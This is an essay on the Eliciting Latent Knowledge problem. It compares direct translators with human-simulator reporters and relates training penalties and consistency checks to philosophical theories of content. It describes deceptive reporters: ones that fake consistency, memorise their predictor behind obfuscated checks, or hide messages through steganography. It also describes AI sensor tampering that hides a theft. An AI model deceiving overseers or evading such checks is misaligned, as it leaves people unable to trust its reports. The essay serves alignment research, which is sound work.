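Because of the operators' cases, T now fits better than B. But B₁ fits better still, only because of the 10 wrong labels. By Bayes' theorem, each wrong label multiplies the odds in favour of B₁ by 99, so four would outweigh initial odds of a million to one in favour of T.

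Wrong labels have this effect only when the mistakes are systematic, so that a reporter can predict them from what people know and see. If people sometimes press the wrong key at random, the reporters that track T and B₁ will both fail to predict those labels, and neither gains an advantage.

One can extend Yudkowsky's example of the strawberry and the pointing finger to errors. If the person with the button presses it for a plastic strawberry, "strawberry" does not fit that press, but "thing that makes her think of a strawberry" does. If someone startles her and she presses it by accident, neither concept fits, and only "event that leads to a press of the button" does. Each kind of mistake favours a concept closer to the label itself. A system that fits all the data, including the mistakes, has therefore learned about the process that produces the labels, which is the finger in Yudkowsky's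 example.

Wrong labels also cause trouble for Dretske's proposal. Suppose a parent takes every porpoise for a dolphin and teaches a child the word "dolphin" accordingly. The structure in the child's head develops to respond to both animals, so its content ought to be "dolphin or porpoise", and the child makes no mistake about porpoises. We say the parent made mistakes because we know what the English word means, but nothing in the history of lessons and corrections marks those lessons as mistaken. The seminar notes make the related complaint that error becomes impossible during learning, when one would expect it to be most common. They suggest a possible reply, that early mistakes are failures to behave as one should, not false beliefs. This may account for the child's own mistakes, but not for those copied from the parent, which the lessons reward.

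The strategies of Christiano and colleagues already include some ways for the designers to reduce the number of wrong labels. One is to use only cases in which people are confident about what happened, which is why a weak AI runs the vault in the simplest strategy. But a good fake makes people confident too. Operators and assistants also correct many of the mistakes that people would make on their own. Reducing the wrong labels from 10 to one shrinks T's disadvantage in average loss from 0.046 to 0.0046 but doesn't remove it. If the designers deleted every wrong label, T and B₁ would be tied again. To put T ahead, they would need to replace wrong labels with correct ones, or add a penalty that raises the simulator's loss by more than the wrong labels raise the direct translator's.

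### Whether a finite history could be enough

Any finite set of cases fits more than one rule, but this can't be the whole difficulty, since children learn what birds are from a few examples. Presumably they can do this because they never consider most of the rules that fit.

Suppose the possible reporters are similarly limited, and that a certain bad reporter disagrees with correct labels on a fraction ε of cases. The probability that it matches all the labels in n randomly chosen cases is

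(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.01 and n is 1,000, this probability is about 0.00004, so the training data will almost certainly expose the bad reporter. If ε is zero, the bad reporter survives however large n is. A finite history can therefore be enough when the revealing cases have some chance of appearing with correct labels. In the counterexamples to the three strategies, they have no such chance.

In its early 2022 contest for ELK proposals, the Alignment Research Center listed some features that make such situations especially hard. Undetectable tampering might have nothing in common that a human could understand with tampering that people can detect. Its early steps might also be useless for detectable tampering, so the designers couldn't approach it gradually from cases they can label. The AI system might even disconnect the camera and the actuators from the world and replace them with a convincing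 simulation, making it impossible to discover afterwards that anything was wrong.

In 1986, Dretske proposed that a creature represents a distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. This proposal doesn't require a closed learning period. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories, such a creature's state can't represent a fixed list of nearer causes instead, because the list keeps growing. The state represents the distant thing because that is what the items on the list have in common. The proposal seems to imply that inborn senses have no definite contents, and by 1988 Dretske appears to have stopped treating such learning as a general requirement.

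The three ELK strategies also keep adding routes by which facts about the diamond can affect the label. At first the only route is the video, then there is the operator's knowledge of the trick, and later an assistant's explanation of how transistors fail. If the designers kept adding routes forever, no fixed list would fit the whole history. But every route leads to the label through what some person believes, so the single condition "the person who writes the label believes the diamond is there" fits however many routes there are. Even an endless history of this kind would separate that condition from T only when the person is mistaken, and then the label would match the belief condition rather than T.

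The main obstacle is the source of the labels rather than their number. Christiano and colleagues say that the designers would benefit from another way of knowing what happened in cases that fool everyone who watches. A transmitter inside the diamond might provide this for some thefts. But it would also introduce a new rival condition, that the transmitter's signal comes from the room. The designers would then need cases in which a robber takes the diamond and leaves the transmitter behind.

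A finite history of labels is enough to fix content only if something else limits which reporters training can produce. Children may already have such limits when their lessons begin, but the reporter's would have to come from the bias of gradient descent or from something the designers add to the loss. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center suspected that better data alone could not solve ELK, and that the loss would probably have to depend on the model's structure as well as its answers. It remained open to methods that evaluate only the answers, but expected the most plausible of these to work by making it computationally difficult for a bad reporter to get a low loss.

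## Penalties on complexity, computation and causal position

If correct labels leave two reporters tied, the designers can still choose between them by how they work. Christiano and colleagues do this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total = loss on the labels + λ · penalty

The penalty measures some feature of the reporter, such as its size or speed, and λ sets how much that feature counts. If two reporters have the same loss, training should favour the one with the smaller penalty. The designers therefore need a feature that gives the direct translator a smaller penalty than the human simulator, no matter how the predictor works.

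### Complexity

A human simulator has to contain a complete model of how people picture the world, because it reruns their reasoning. A direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's states, and can leave out how the concepts relate to one another. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour translation. Engineers have rough ways to penalise complexity, such as weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. They could increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question. A translator that reports only where diamonds are needs very few concepts, whereas a simulator still needs most of the human model.

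This advantage can disappear as the predictor grows. The human model gets no more complicated, but translation may, with no obvious limit. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that counts the people in a room. The translation may be short if the predictor works with rigid bodies, but it gets longer with each further layer, such as molecules, atoms or fields. They admit that the example is not very realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but they think other mismatches could have the same effect.

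Their Game of Life world makes the comparison more exact. The people in it know a few kinds of object by their size, their movement and how they arise. One kind has 5 live cells and moves diagonally at speed 1, and another has 13 and moves in a straight line at speed 2. The human simulator needs only this theory, but the direct translator also needs the exact pattern of cells for each kind. The list of patterns grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the human theory grows more slowly.

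Suppose there are five kinds of object, each a pattern in a square of cells, and storing a pattern takes one bit per cell. Suppose also that the human theory takes 2,000 bits when the squares are 5 cells wide. Larger patterns lengthen the theory only because the objects' sizes take more digits to write down.

| Width of each pattern | Bits for the translator's patterns | Bits for the simulator's human theory |
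|---|---|---|
| 5 cells | 125 | 2,000 |
| 20 cells | 2,000 | 2,020 |
| 100 cells | 50,000 | 2,045 |

The penalty favours the translator at a width of 5, barely favours it at 20, and strongly favours the simulator at 100.

The calculation assumes that the patterns have no shorter description. A repeating pattern doesn't need one bit per cell, and a real diamond repeats a small arrangement of carbon atoms throughout the crystal. So "diamond" might have a short translation even in a predictor that works with atoms. Nobody knows of such a short atomic description of a person, so counting the people in a room is the harder test.

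One proposal that won a prize in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest is meant to avoid long translations by building them up gradually. The designers train a series of increasingly powerful predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalise only the difference between each reporter and the one before. For the first, simple predictor, training should produce a translator. After that, a small update to the translator should incur a smaller penalty than replacing it with a simulator.

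The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, it might reason only about whole objects at first and then begin to reason about cells too, giving the new method little weight. There may be no method in between the two, in which case the translator would have to grow suddenly. With patterns 100 cells wide, it would need another 50,000 bits, while a human simulator for the new method would need only about 2,000. Training could then produce a mixture that translates when the predictor reasons about objects and simulates a human when it reasons about cells.

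### Lewis and natural properties

The complexity penalty resembles a theory of reference that philosophers often attribute to David Lewis. On this theory, when people's use of a word fits several candidate referents, the word refers to the most natural one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis held that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. He thought fundamental physics was the best guide to which properties are perfectly natural.

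Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, describes a trade-off between how well an interpretation fits people's use of a language and how natural a meaning it gives each word. (This is not the Williams who wrote about structural correspondence.) In one of his examples, Newton's use of the word "mass" fits both rest mass and a quantity that also includes energy of motion. Physicists now find rest mass more interesting and usually call it simply "mass", so we tend to say that Newton meant rest mass.

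Naturalness also excludes deliberately scrambled interpretations, which pair each object with another and adjust the meanings of all the words so that every sentence keeps its truth conditions. *Lewisian naturalness* explains that scrambling adds clauses to the definitions and makes them longer, so naturalness favors the ordinary interpretation.

In the training formula, the loss corresponds to fit and the penalty to naturalness. But on Lewis's view naturalness depends on the length of a meaning's definition, while the complexity penalty depends on the length of the reporter's mechanism. A definition of B has to mention a human, a video and a belief that the diamond is there, so B is presumably much less natural than T. If only the training cases count as use, then on his view "yes" should mean T. The complexity penalty can still favour a simulator, because a simulator can be the shorter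 mechanism even if the condition it tracks has the longer definition. The designers can't just penalise long definitions of the condition, because they would first have to find out which condition each reporter tracks.

Both kinds of length also depend on the choice of language. Lewis noticed that any theory can be stated in one short sentence by inventing a predicate that means "is such that the whole theory holds". He therefore measured length in a language whose predicates stand for perfectly natural properties. This may still leave some freedom, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* point out that the ranking can depend on which ways of combining predicates are allowed.

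A network can provide something like Lewis's invented predicate. If the predictor contains a good model of human behaviour, the reporter can reuse it, which makes "what a human would say" very short to specify. Christiano and colleagues expect such reuse if the predictor and reporter are trained together. But they concentrate on reporters that build their own model of people, because preventing reuse wouldn't prevent a reporter from building one.

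*Against Magnetism* (2013) argues that there is no evidence that Lewis endorsed the view. Williams attributes it to him but thinks his version has implausible commitments. According to Williams, naturalness matters because it helps to define what makes one theory simpler than another. The view gives the designers a reason to interpret "yes" as T, but it doesn't assure them that the reporter will track T.

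### Computation time

The designers could penalise slow reporters instead of complicated ones. A human simulator has to run inference through the whole human model to answer even one question, while a direct translator may be able to look the answer up. A similar difficulty arises if the predictor is large enough. If it has 10¹³ nodes, the translator might have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question. In the Game of Life, a translator checks every cell of an object's pattern, while the simulator works with counts of live cells. Christiano and colleagues assume that these counts get coarser as objects get larger, so the simulator's work grows more slowly than the translator's.

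However, the direct translator can have an advantage that grows with the predictor, because it can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. Suppose a robber enters one of 10,000 codes, and the first part of the video shows the code only in scrambled form. The code also affects the later images in scrambled form, so the predictor has to try codes until it finds the right one. The operator who labels this case knows the code. A direct translator can read the code from the predictor's states, while a simulator that starts from the video has to repeat the search.

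This advantage disappears when the inference is too easy. If the simulator can run the human model exactly in a modest amount of time, that time stays the same as the predictor grows, and eventually translation takes longer. Exact inference can't always be fast, because the world contains problems like breaking strong encryption. But an encrypted message gives the translator no advantage if the predictor can't read it. The training data would need problems that the predictor has solved, that people can label, and that take a long time to solve again.

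Even that might not be enough, because a reporter could copy the robber's code from the predictor and still simulate a human when someone asks about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues consider this training strategy more hopeful than the earlier ones, and can't rule out that a clever dataset would give direct translation a large enough advantage. They would also count it as progress if the best reporter had to contain a direct translator somewhere, even if it sometimes used other methods.

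The closest theories of content are those, like Millikan's, that give an important role to a representation's consumer, the mechanism that uses it. The reporter is a consumer of the predictor's states. When a translator saves time by using the predictor's signal for a theft, its answer is correct because the signal correlates with thefts. But the human simulator is also a consumer of the predictor's states. It uses the ones that encode the video, which are useful to it because they match what people will see. Such a theory can describe what each reporter relies on, but the time penalty favours the translator only if relying on the theft signal is quicker.

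### Position in the predictor's computation

The predictor computes the second part of the video last, because that is its final output. The human simulator needs this output, but the direct translator needs only the states that represent the diamond, which come earlier, or "upstream". The designers can therefore let the reporter choose which of the predictor's states to read, and penalise it for all the computation needed to produce them. They also have to penalise the reporter's own computation. Otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest of the computation itself without penalty.

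Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a robber who puts up a fake screen, steals the diamond and leaves. Later the screen rips. A direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes it. A human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether people will notice, which here depends on the rip.

The counterexample is a reporter that reads the predictor's states in order and stops when it can justify an answer. It answers "yes" if it finds an argument that the diamond is in the room, or an argument that a human will believe the diamond is there. When the predictor is very large, reading further states takes so much computation that even a long search for such arguments can reduce the total.

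Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and plans to take the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. When he tampers with the camera, it is uncertain whether he will take the diamond, but already certain that no human will believe he has. The disjunctive reporter stops at this point and answers "yes". If the robber then takes the diamond, the answer is wrong and the owner gets no warning.

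Training would favour this shortcut because T and B agree throughout the data, so the shortcut causes no errors there. Suppose a technician switches the camera to a recording of the diamond, and nobody touches the real one. The label "yes" is correct, and an argument for B is available before an argument for T. Suppose also that 50 of the owner's 1,000 cases are like this, all of them among the 600 labelled "yes". The predictor might settle T at step 40 in every case, and B at step 20 in those 50 cases and at step 70 in the other 950.

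| Reporter | Average number of the predictor's steps | Labels missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 40 | 0 |
| Human simulator | 67.5 | 0 |
| Answers "yes" on an argument for T or B, and "no" once T is excluded | 39 | 0 |
| Answers "yes" on an argument for T or B, and "no" only once both are excluded | 51 | 0 |

For simplicity, the table leaves out the computation needed to search for arguments. It shows that a few convenient cases can be enough for a shortcut to use less computation than translation, and that the reporter using the least computation need not track "T or B" exactly. In a hidden theft, that reporter answers "yes" if it finds the tampering first, but may answer "no" if it finds the theft first. The reporter in the last row does track the disjunction, but with these numbers it uses more computation than the translator because it has to check what people will believe about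 every visible theft.

Several entrants in the 2022 contest proposed related penalties, including one on the number of states that the reporter reads. The Alignment Research Center replied that determining what people will believe may require fewer states than determining what is true, so a reporter that chooses which states to read in each case can still take the shortcut.

Forcing the reporter to read the same few states every time removes that choice, but the predictor may not store a given fact in a fixed place. It might keep a list of claims in an internal language, where each claim's position depends on when the predictor added it. Another idea was to give each of many reporters a random selection of states, hoping that some would get enough to translate but not enough to simulate. This fails if simulation needs far fewer states than translation, because almost every selection that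 allows translation then also allows simulation.

### Fodor's test applied to the three reporters

A preference for upstream states is a preference for distant causes over near ones. Fodor's own answer to the disjunction problem also ranks causes, though by how they depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories gives three conditions for a state to mean X:

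1. It is a law that Xs cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, it does so only because Xs do, and Xs would still cause the state if the other thing stopped doing so.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. Foxes cause the state that means "dog" only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped causing the state, foxes would stop too, but if people learned to recognise foxes, only the foxes would stop causing it. The third condition excludes cases like that of Pavlov's dogs, in which a bell came to cause salivation because food already did. Without that condition, the theory might imply that salivation means food.

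We can apply the test to the reporters by breaking one link at a time and seeing which others remain. Cases in which the events have already happened are simplest, since a future diamond can't cause anything.

In the direct translator, the diamond affects one of the predictor's states, and that state produces "yes". B usually accompanies "yes" too, but only because the diamond's presence usually leads to both. If the diamond's presence no longer produced "yes", B would no longer accompany "yes". If people stopped trusting cameras, B would fail, but the diamond would still produce "yes". So the content of "yes" is T.

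In the human simulator, the diamond's presence (T) produces a convincing video (B), which produces "yes". If the camera breaks and no longer shows the diamond, T no longer leads to "yes", but a convincing fake still does. If convincing videos stopped producing "yes", T would stop producing it too. The link from T to "yes" depends on the link from B to "yes", but not the other way round, so the content is B.

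The disjunctive reporter has one search for arguments about the diamond and another for arguments about human belief. Deleting either search leaves the other working.

| Reporter | Link from B after the link from T breaks | Link from T after the link from B breaks | Content of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | disappears | survives | T |
| Human simulator | survives | disappears | B |
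| Disjunctive reporter | survives | survives | "T or B", if a disjunction can appear in a law |

Neither T nor B alone can be the content of the disjunctive reporter's "yes", because each can produce it without the other. Fodor designed his theory to avoid disjunctive contents where they seem wrong, as with dogs and foxes. Here a disjunction seems right, because it describes what makes the reporter say "yes". On this interpretation, the reporter's "yes" about a hidden theft is true.

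These results become less clear once we include the intermediate causal steps. The encyclopedia's entry describes an objection in which dogs cause a state only through one visual pattern. If dogs changed their appearance, the pattern would still cause the state, but if the pattern stopped causing the state, dogs would too. The theory then implies that the state means the pattern rather than dogs. The entry calls a single pattern unrealistic for people, but a translator might read a single state of the predictor. Its "yes" would then mean that this state is active. For the same reason, the simulator's "yes" would mean that the video looks a certain way.

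One could repair the theory by excluding everything on the path from the diamond to the answer. This would restore T as the content for the translator. But it might also assign T to the simulator, because B is about how convincing the video is and would be excluded along with the video. A theory that counts people as seeing diamonds, and not just patterns of light, may also have to count the human simulator as making claims about diamonds.

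Another objection, from Adams and Aizawa, is that electrodes could produce the brain state for "dog" whether or not dogs could produce it, so the second condition would rarely hold. The problem is even more obvious for networks, since researchers can set an internal state to any value.

Even if Fodor's theory had none of these problems, the designers couldn't use it to predict which reporter their training will yield. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that we have to check actual cases to see whether the laws depend on one another in the required way, and can't just consider hypothetical cases that satisfy Fodor's conditions. The designers could examine a reporter's links only after training it. All three reporters match the labels, and their penalties depend on how early various arguments become available in the training data, but asymmetric dependence implies nothing about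 the match or the penalties.

### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A direct translator works like a dictionary for one language. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes have the same value. In a different predictor, those nodes would stand for other things, and the answers would be gibberish. The human simulator needs only the nodes that encode the video, so it would work with any predictor that encodes videos in the same way. The designers could therefore penalise a reporter by

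log(number of predictors it works well with)

Here "works well" means roughly that people find the reporter's answers plausible given the predicted videos. Nobody could count all these predictors, so Christiano and colleagues propose searching for a simpler predictor with which the reporter still works well. The more the search can simplify the real predictor without making the answers implausible, the larger the penalty.

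They also give a justification based on complexity. If we know how people picture the world, we can learn a lot about the predictor from a translator, because it shows how the predictor's nodes correspond to human concepts. We could then describe the predictor more briefly, and this saving might offset much of the translator's own length. We would learn much less about the predictor from the human simulator.

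The counterexample is a human simulator that memorises its predictor. Before each answer, it checks a random detail of the predictor against its stored copy. If they match, it simulates a human as usual. Otherwise, it may answer nonsensically. This reporter works with exactly one predictor, so it gets the best possible score on the new penalty, and the check takes very little time.

The stored copy makes the reporter longer, but perhaps not by much. A predictor with a huge number of nodes can still have a short description if the same rules apply everywhere. The rules of the Game of Life fit in 18 bits, since they only specify whether a cell will be alive in the next step, given whether it is alive now and how many of its eight neighbours are. Suppose the penalty is 60,000 bits for the ordinary simulator and zero for the translator. With patterns 100 cells wide, the totals are about 62,000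 bits for the simulator and 50,000 for the translator, so the penalty favours the translator. But a simulator that memorises the rules needs only about 2,063 bits, plus a little for the check.

A real predictor also needs information about how the world is likely to start out, which is much harder to describe than the rules. In a world with people, this includes a lot about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, because both reporters describe how people answer questions and so help equally to shorten that part of the predictor's description. They don't consider the question completely settled.

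Two entrants in the 2022 contest proposed also penalising a reporter that someone could easily alter to work with many predictors. This penalty could catch the memorising reporter if its check were easy to remove. The Alignment Research Center replied that training could produce an obfuscated version, with its check so entangled with everything else that removing it would be as hard as building a human simulator from scratch. Such a reporter could still be simpler than a direct translator.

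The specificity penalty is meant to exclude reporters that would fit almost any predictor. Theories of content based on structural correspondence face a similar problem, since a correspondence that someone could construct for almost any system reveals little about a particular one. But Shea and others require a system to exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success. The memorising reporter's check doesn't help it answer correctly, so on their accounts the check would not give the answers any new content. The penalty still favours the check, because it measures only whether the reporter depends on the predictor's details, not whether it uses them to find the answer.

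### Answers that vary

Only the direct translator can give different answers in two cases with the same predicted video and actions. Some contest entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict, or whose answers change more when the predictor's state changes.

A human simulator can get this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the outcome of a random choice. Given a video, it works out how likely a human would think each possible state of the world is. It then uses the seed to pick one and answers as if it were real. In the training cases people are confident about what happened, so its pick will almost always agree with the label.

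This reporter's answers can even vary more than the translator's. Suppose that among videos of a certain kind, one in 100 hides a theft, but people would put the chance at one in ten. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer that is "no" with probability p is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty is about 0.08 bits for the direct translator, where p is 0.01, and about 0.47 bits for the reporter that uses a random seed, where p is 0.1. A reward for unpredictable answers would favour the second reporter, although its "no" is unrelated to whether a theft took place.

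Like this proposal, Neander's theory distinguishes the direct translator by its sensitivity, but to the diamond rather than to the predictor's state. The designers can measure how much an answer changes with the predictor's state, but they can't tell from this which differences in the world the answer reflects. The Alignment Research Center gave the best proposals of this kind only an honourable mention, because they fail whenever simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, a situation its report had already described.

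If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful AI system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. They would do this because they expect most failed reporters to resemble human simulators, which miss hidden tampering. But they warn that this reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another. A reporter that uses a random seed would raise alarms about safe plans and would report a hidden theft only by chance.

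## Consistency, usefulness and the reasons behind correct answers

If a reporter uses a random seed, its answers might look odd only when someone compares many of them. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider running the predictor on many inputs and having people check whether the reporter's answers are consistent. In the simplest check, two plans lead to nearly the same actions and images, but the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that one, it may be a human simulator.

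### A suspicious correlation

A less obvious check uses probabilities. Suppose a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Under a certain set of plans, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping him and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2 per cent of the time.

Some of these plans share a harmless-looking property X, such as accessing one location in memory again and again. This can corrupt nearby locations, which is a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor has learned this and gives tampering a probability of 49 per cent when X holds. A human can notice X but doesn't understand its significance, and so still gives tampering 1 per cent. If both treat tampering and a successful defence as independent, their probabilities that the diamond will look safe, given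 X, are

predictor: 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 ≈ 0.495

human: 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.020

The direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities. The human simulator starts from the predicted video. If the diamond looks gone, the simulator reports neither tampering nor a safe diamond. If the diamond looks safe, the simulator reasons as a human would and treats tampering and a safe diamond as equally likely explanations. Each has a probability of 0.01 / 0.0199 ≈ 0.503, and the probability of both together is 0.0001 / 0.0199 ≈ 0.005. Multiplying these by 0.495, the predictor's probability of a safe-looking video, gives the simulator's overall probabilities.

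| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Human simulator | 24.9% | 24.9% | 0.25% | 6.2% |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 per cent as the simulator's figure for "both", but the method they describe in a footnote for calculating the simulator's probabilities gives 0.25 per cent. They seem to have left out the last multiplication. The argument still holds, because either figure is far below 6.2 per cent.

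The simulator hardly ever reports both events because either one is enough to explain a safe-looking video. This produces a correlation only when the human's and the predictor's probabilities that the diamond will look safe differ. If the predictor's probability were also 2 per cent, the simulator would reproduce the human's probabilities, under which the two events are independent. If it were 1 per cent, the simulator would report both events twice as often as independence implies. The designers therefore need to find out whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance of a safe-looking video given X. They can find this out by questioning the reporter about many random inputs, and can then penalise the correlation that a simulator would show.

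The direct translator might report a negative correlation too, perhaps because the vault has enough resources to stop the robber or to tamper, but not both. But the simulator's correlation will be more strongly negative whenever people underestimate the chance that the diamond will look safe.

### How to fake consistency

The human simulator handles each case separately, so it does nothing to make its answers agree across cases. Training against these checks would favour a reporter that coordinates its answers. Christiano and colleagues hope that such coordination might be harder than telling the truth, and they draw an analogy with a result in the theory of computation. A questioner with little computing power can verify many more claims by questioning two witnesses who can't communicate than by questioning one. Neither witness knows what the other was asked, so they need a story that stays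 consistent under every possible combination of questions. Similarly, if a reporter has no access to the other inputs the designers will compare, honest translation might take the least computation of any way to stay consistent.

But a dishonest reporter may have an easier way to pass the check. It can simulate a human, look for properties of the case that would produce a suspicious correlation, and adjust its answers to cancel that correlation. In the example, it could report tampering in 28.9 per cent of the cases with X, a safe diamond in 28.9 per cent, and both in 8.4 per cent. The two events would then look independent, and the diamond would still look safe in 49.5 per cent of cases. The reporter would only have to answer "both" for about 17 per cent of safe-looking videos instead of 0.5 per cent. It would then be calling the diamond safe 29 times as often as the predictor's own information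 supports.

The reporter does have to learn which way people are wrong about X. It could do this by running the predictor many times, which might take more computation than translation, but a much smaller model may be enough to reveal the human error. Christiano and colleagues imagine a model twice the size of the human's and a predictor 10¹² times the size of the human's. If computation is proportional to size, a million runs of the smaller model take 1/500,000 as much computation as one run of the predictor.

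Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. In practice, people choosing between consistent stories also rely on other preferences, such as a preference for simple theories. They don't consider this argument conclusive, and they think some check might still give translation a large advantage. But human beliefs also contain systematic errors, so a dishonest reporter that adjusts its answers to those beliefs can seem more consistent than an honest one.

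Sam Marks won a prize in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest for a different consistency check. It uses a series of thefts in which a robber raises a fake screen, taking one second the first time and half as long on each later attempt. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives similar answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator changes from "no" to "yes". The designers could penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot between situations that differ only slightly.

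It is hard to measure how much the world has changed, because a small change in the predictor's internal state may represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores sentences, for example, adding "not" to one of them can turn a description of a world where the diamond is present into one where it is missing. The direct translator's answers should then change abruptly, so the penalty could favour the simulator.

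### Roles and cheap truth

Consistency checks resemble conceptual role theories, which hold that a state's content depends on its role among other states. For example, a state that means "it is raining and cold" leads to the beliefs that it is raining and that it is cold, and those two beliefs together lead back to it. On such a theory, a reporter's "yes" could be about a diamond only if it had the right connections with answers about matters such as theft, hardness and location. A reporter that uses a random seed may give answers that lack these connections.

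One approach that Christiano and colleagues find promising uses roles to shorten a translator. Instead of storing which arrangement of quarks makes up a diamond, the reporter could store a few facts, such as that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle. It would then search the predictor for anything that fits them. This might take less storage than a human simulator, which needs everything people believe about diamonds. But the search may find a function that simulates human belief unless such functions are already excluded, and Christiano and colleagues don't know whether a short description can exclude them.

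In the late 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a much more general problem. If a theory is consistent, logic guarantees that some collection of objects, with suitable relations among them, would make all its sentences true. As long as the world contains the right number of things, we can pair each with one of those objects and use the pairing to interpret the theory's words. The theory is then true of the world, whatever else the world is like.

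For example, suppose a theory consists only of the claim that there are three things, one of which, the diamond, is on another, the pedestal. The room actually contains a lamp, a chair and a robber. Let "diamond" refer to the lamp, "pedestal" to the chair, and "on" to a relation that holds only between the lamp and the chair. The theory is then true, even though the diamond is gone.

An obvious reply is that "diamond" must have the right causal connection to diamonds. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that "causal connection" can be reinterpreted like any other phrase. Lewis and others objected that a causal connection can restrict what a word refers to whether or not anyone describes it, though Lewis's own restriction was naturalness. Their objection seems right, but it means that consistency alone doesn't fix content.

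The same argument is a problem for ELK. We can think of a translator as an interpretation that assigns each human word to some pattern in the predictor's states. Training looks for an interpretation that makes people's labels true, and nothing in the predictor prevents the word "diamond" from being assigned to the wrong pattern. So guaranteeing that training produced a translator wouldn't be enough, because the translator could work out what a human would say and then construct an interpretation that makes it true. Its answers would be true in the logician's sense, but truth in this sense is easy to achieve, and the owner would lose the diamond to the same hidden thefts as with a human simulator.

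More labels would rule out many wrong interpretations, because few parts of the world have exactly the same structure. But they wouldn't rule out a translator that constructs a new interpretation for each case. There is no obvious reason training would favor this translator over plain simulation, since constructing the interpretations is extra work. Still, because such a translator is possible, "a translation that makes the labels true" is too weak a description of what the designers want.

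The history of the predictor's internal signals could help narrow the choice. The name "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and other people learned it from them. Similarly, experts could watch the predictor during training, interpret each signal when it first appears, and track it as the network grows. If the next training images show cats, for instance, the experts can expect a signal for cats. A reporter could learn from their interpretations, using the past and present states of each part of the network and the data that shaped it.

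Such a reporter would have to take the predictor's structure into account, which is an improvement on learning from labels about the room. It would still copy the experts' systematic mistakes, and a signal's function might change as the predictor develops. The history also leaves some of the original question open, because a signal that first appears when the predictor learns from faked images that end appears in response to both thefts and pictures of bare pedestals. The astronomers could explain that they were naming a planet and not a spot of light in a telescope, but the predictor's signals come with no such explanation.

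A more direct method, which won Abram Demski a prize in the Alignment Research Center's contest, is to make the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes one of the reporter's answers. The designers then rerun the later parts of the predictor's computation and ask the reporter other questions. Suppose they change the answer to "Is the diamond in the room at noon?" from "yes" to "no". If the reporter is a translator, rerunning the predictor should make the diamond absent at one o'clock too. If it is a human simulator, the smallest change might affect only the predicted image at noon, leaving the diamond visible an hour later. The prize meant that the idea survived the counterexamples the organisation had already listed, not that it solved ELK.

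### Answers that another system has to use

In all of these strategies, training rewards the reporter's answers without anyone having to act on them. This matters on Millikan's theory, in which the consumer of a representation determines its content. As Artiga describes the theory, a sender produces a signal that leads a receiver to act, and both get their functions from natural selection or a similar process. To find the signal's content, we explain how the receiver performed its function when it succeeded in the past, leaving out background conditions such as constant gravity. The content is whatever feature of the surroundings the explanation still has to mention.

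Artiga's example is a group of dragonfly neurons that fire only when a small target moves across the visual field in a certain direction. Their activity steers the dragonfly along a path that catches its prey about 95 per cent of the time. Suppose for simplicity that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. The neurons are the sender and the motor system is the receiver. Once the neurons have fired, the dragonfly's success depends on whether a mosquito is there, and the pattern of light on its retina makes no further difference. The signal therefore means that there is a mosquito, or at least something about the mosquito rather than the light.

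If the owner of the vault is the receiver, this theory favours T over B. The owner uses "yes" to approve plans, and an approval succeeds only if the diamond stays in the room, whatever anyone believes. So if the owner had relied on a human simulator for years, and had kept using it because the diamond stayed safe, its "yes" could mean T. A "yes" after a hidden theft would then be false. During ordinary training, however, the reporter has no such history, and its answers only have to match the labels.

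Many contest entrants proposed training an auxiliary AI system to do some task using the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter when its answers help. According to the Alignment Research Center, the most common task was guessing the predictor's internal states. Other tasks were predicting future observations, tampering with sensors and defending them. The entrants hoped that true answers would be unusually useful, especially to an auxiliary system with limited computing power. A reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed also passes on information about that state, but recovering it might take too much computation.

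The simplest way for a reporter to defeat this is steganography, hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. If a reporter has 16 ways of phrasing "yes", its choice of phrasing can carry 4 bits of information, while a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. It can also hide information in answers that people can't check. With one hidden theft in 100 videos, as in the earlier example, an honest answer carries about 0.08 bits on average. A reporter that uses "yes" and "no" equally often as a private code can send a full bit, about 12 times as much.

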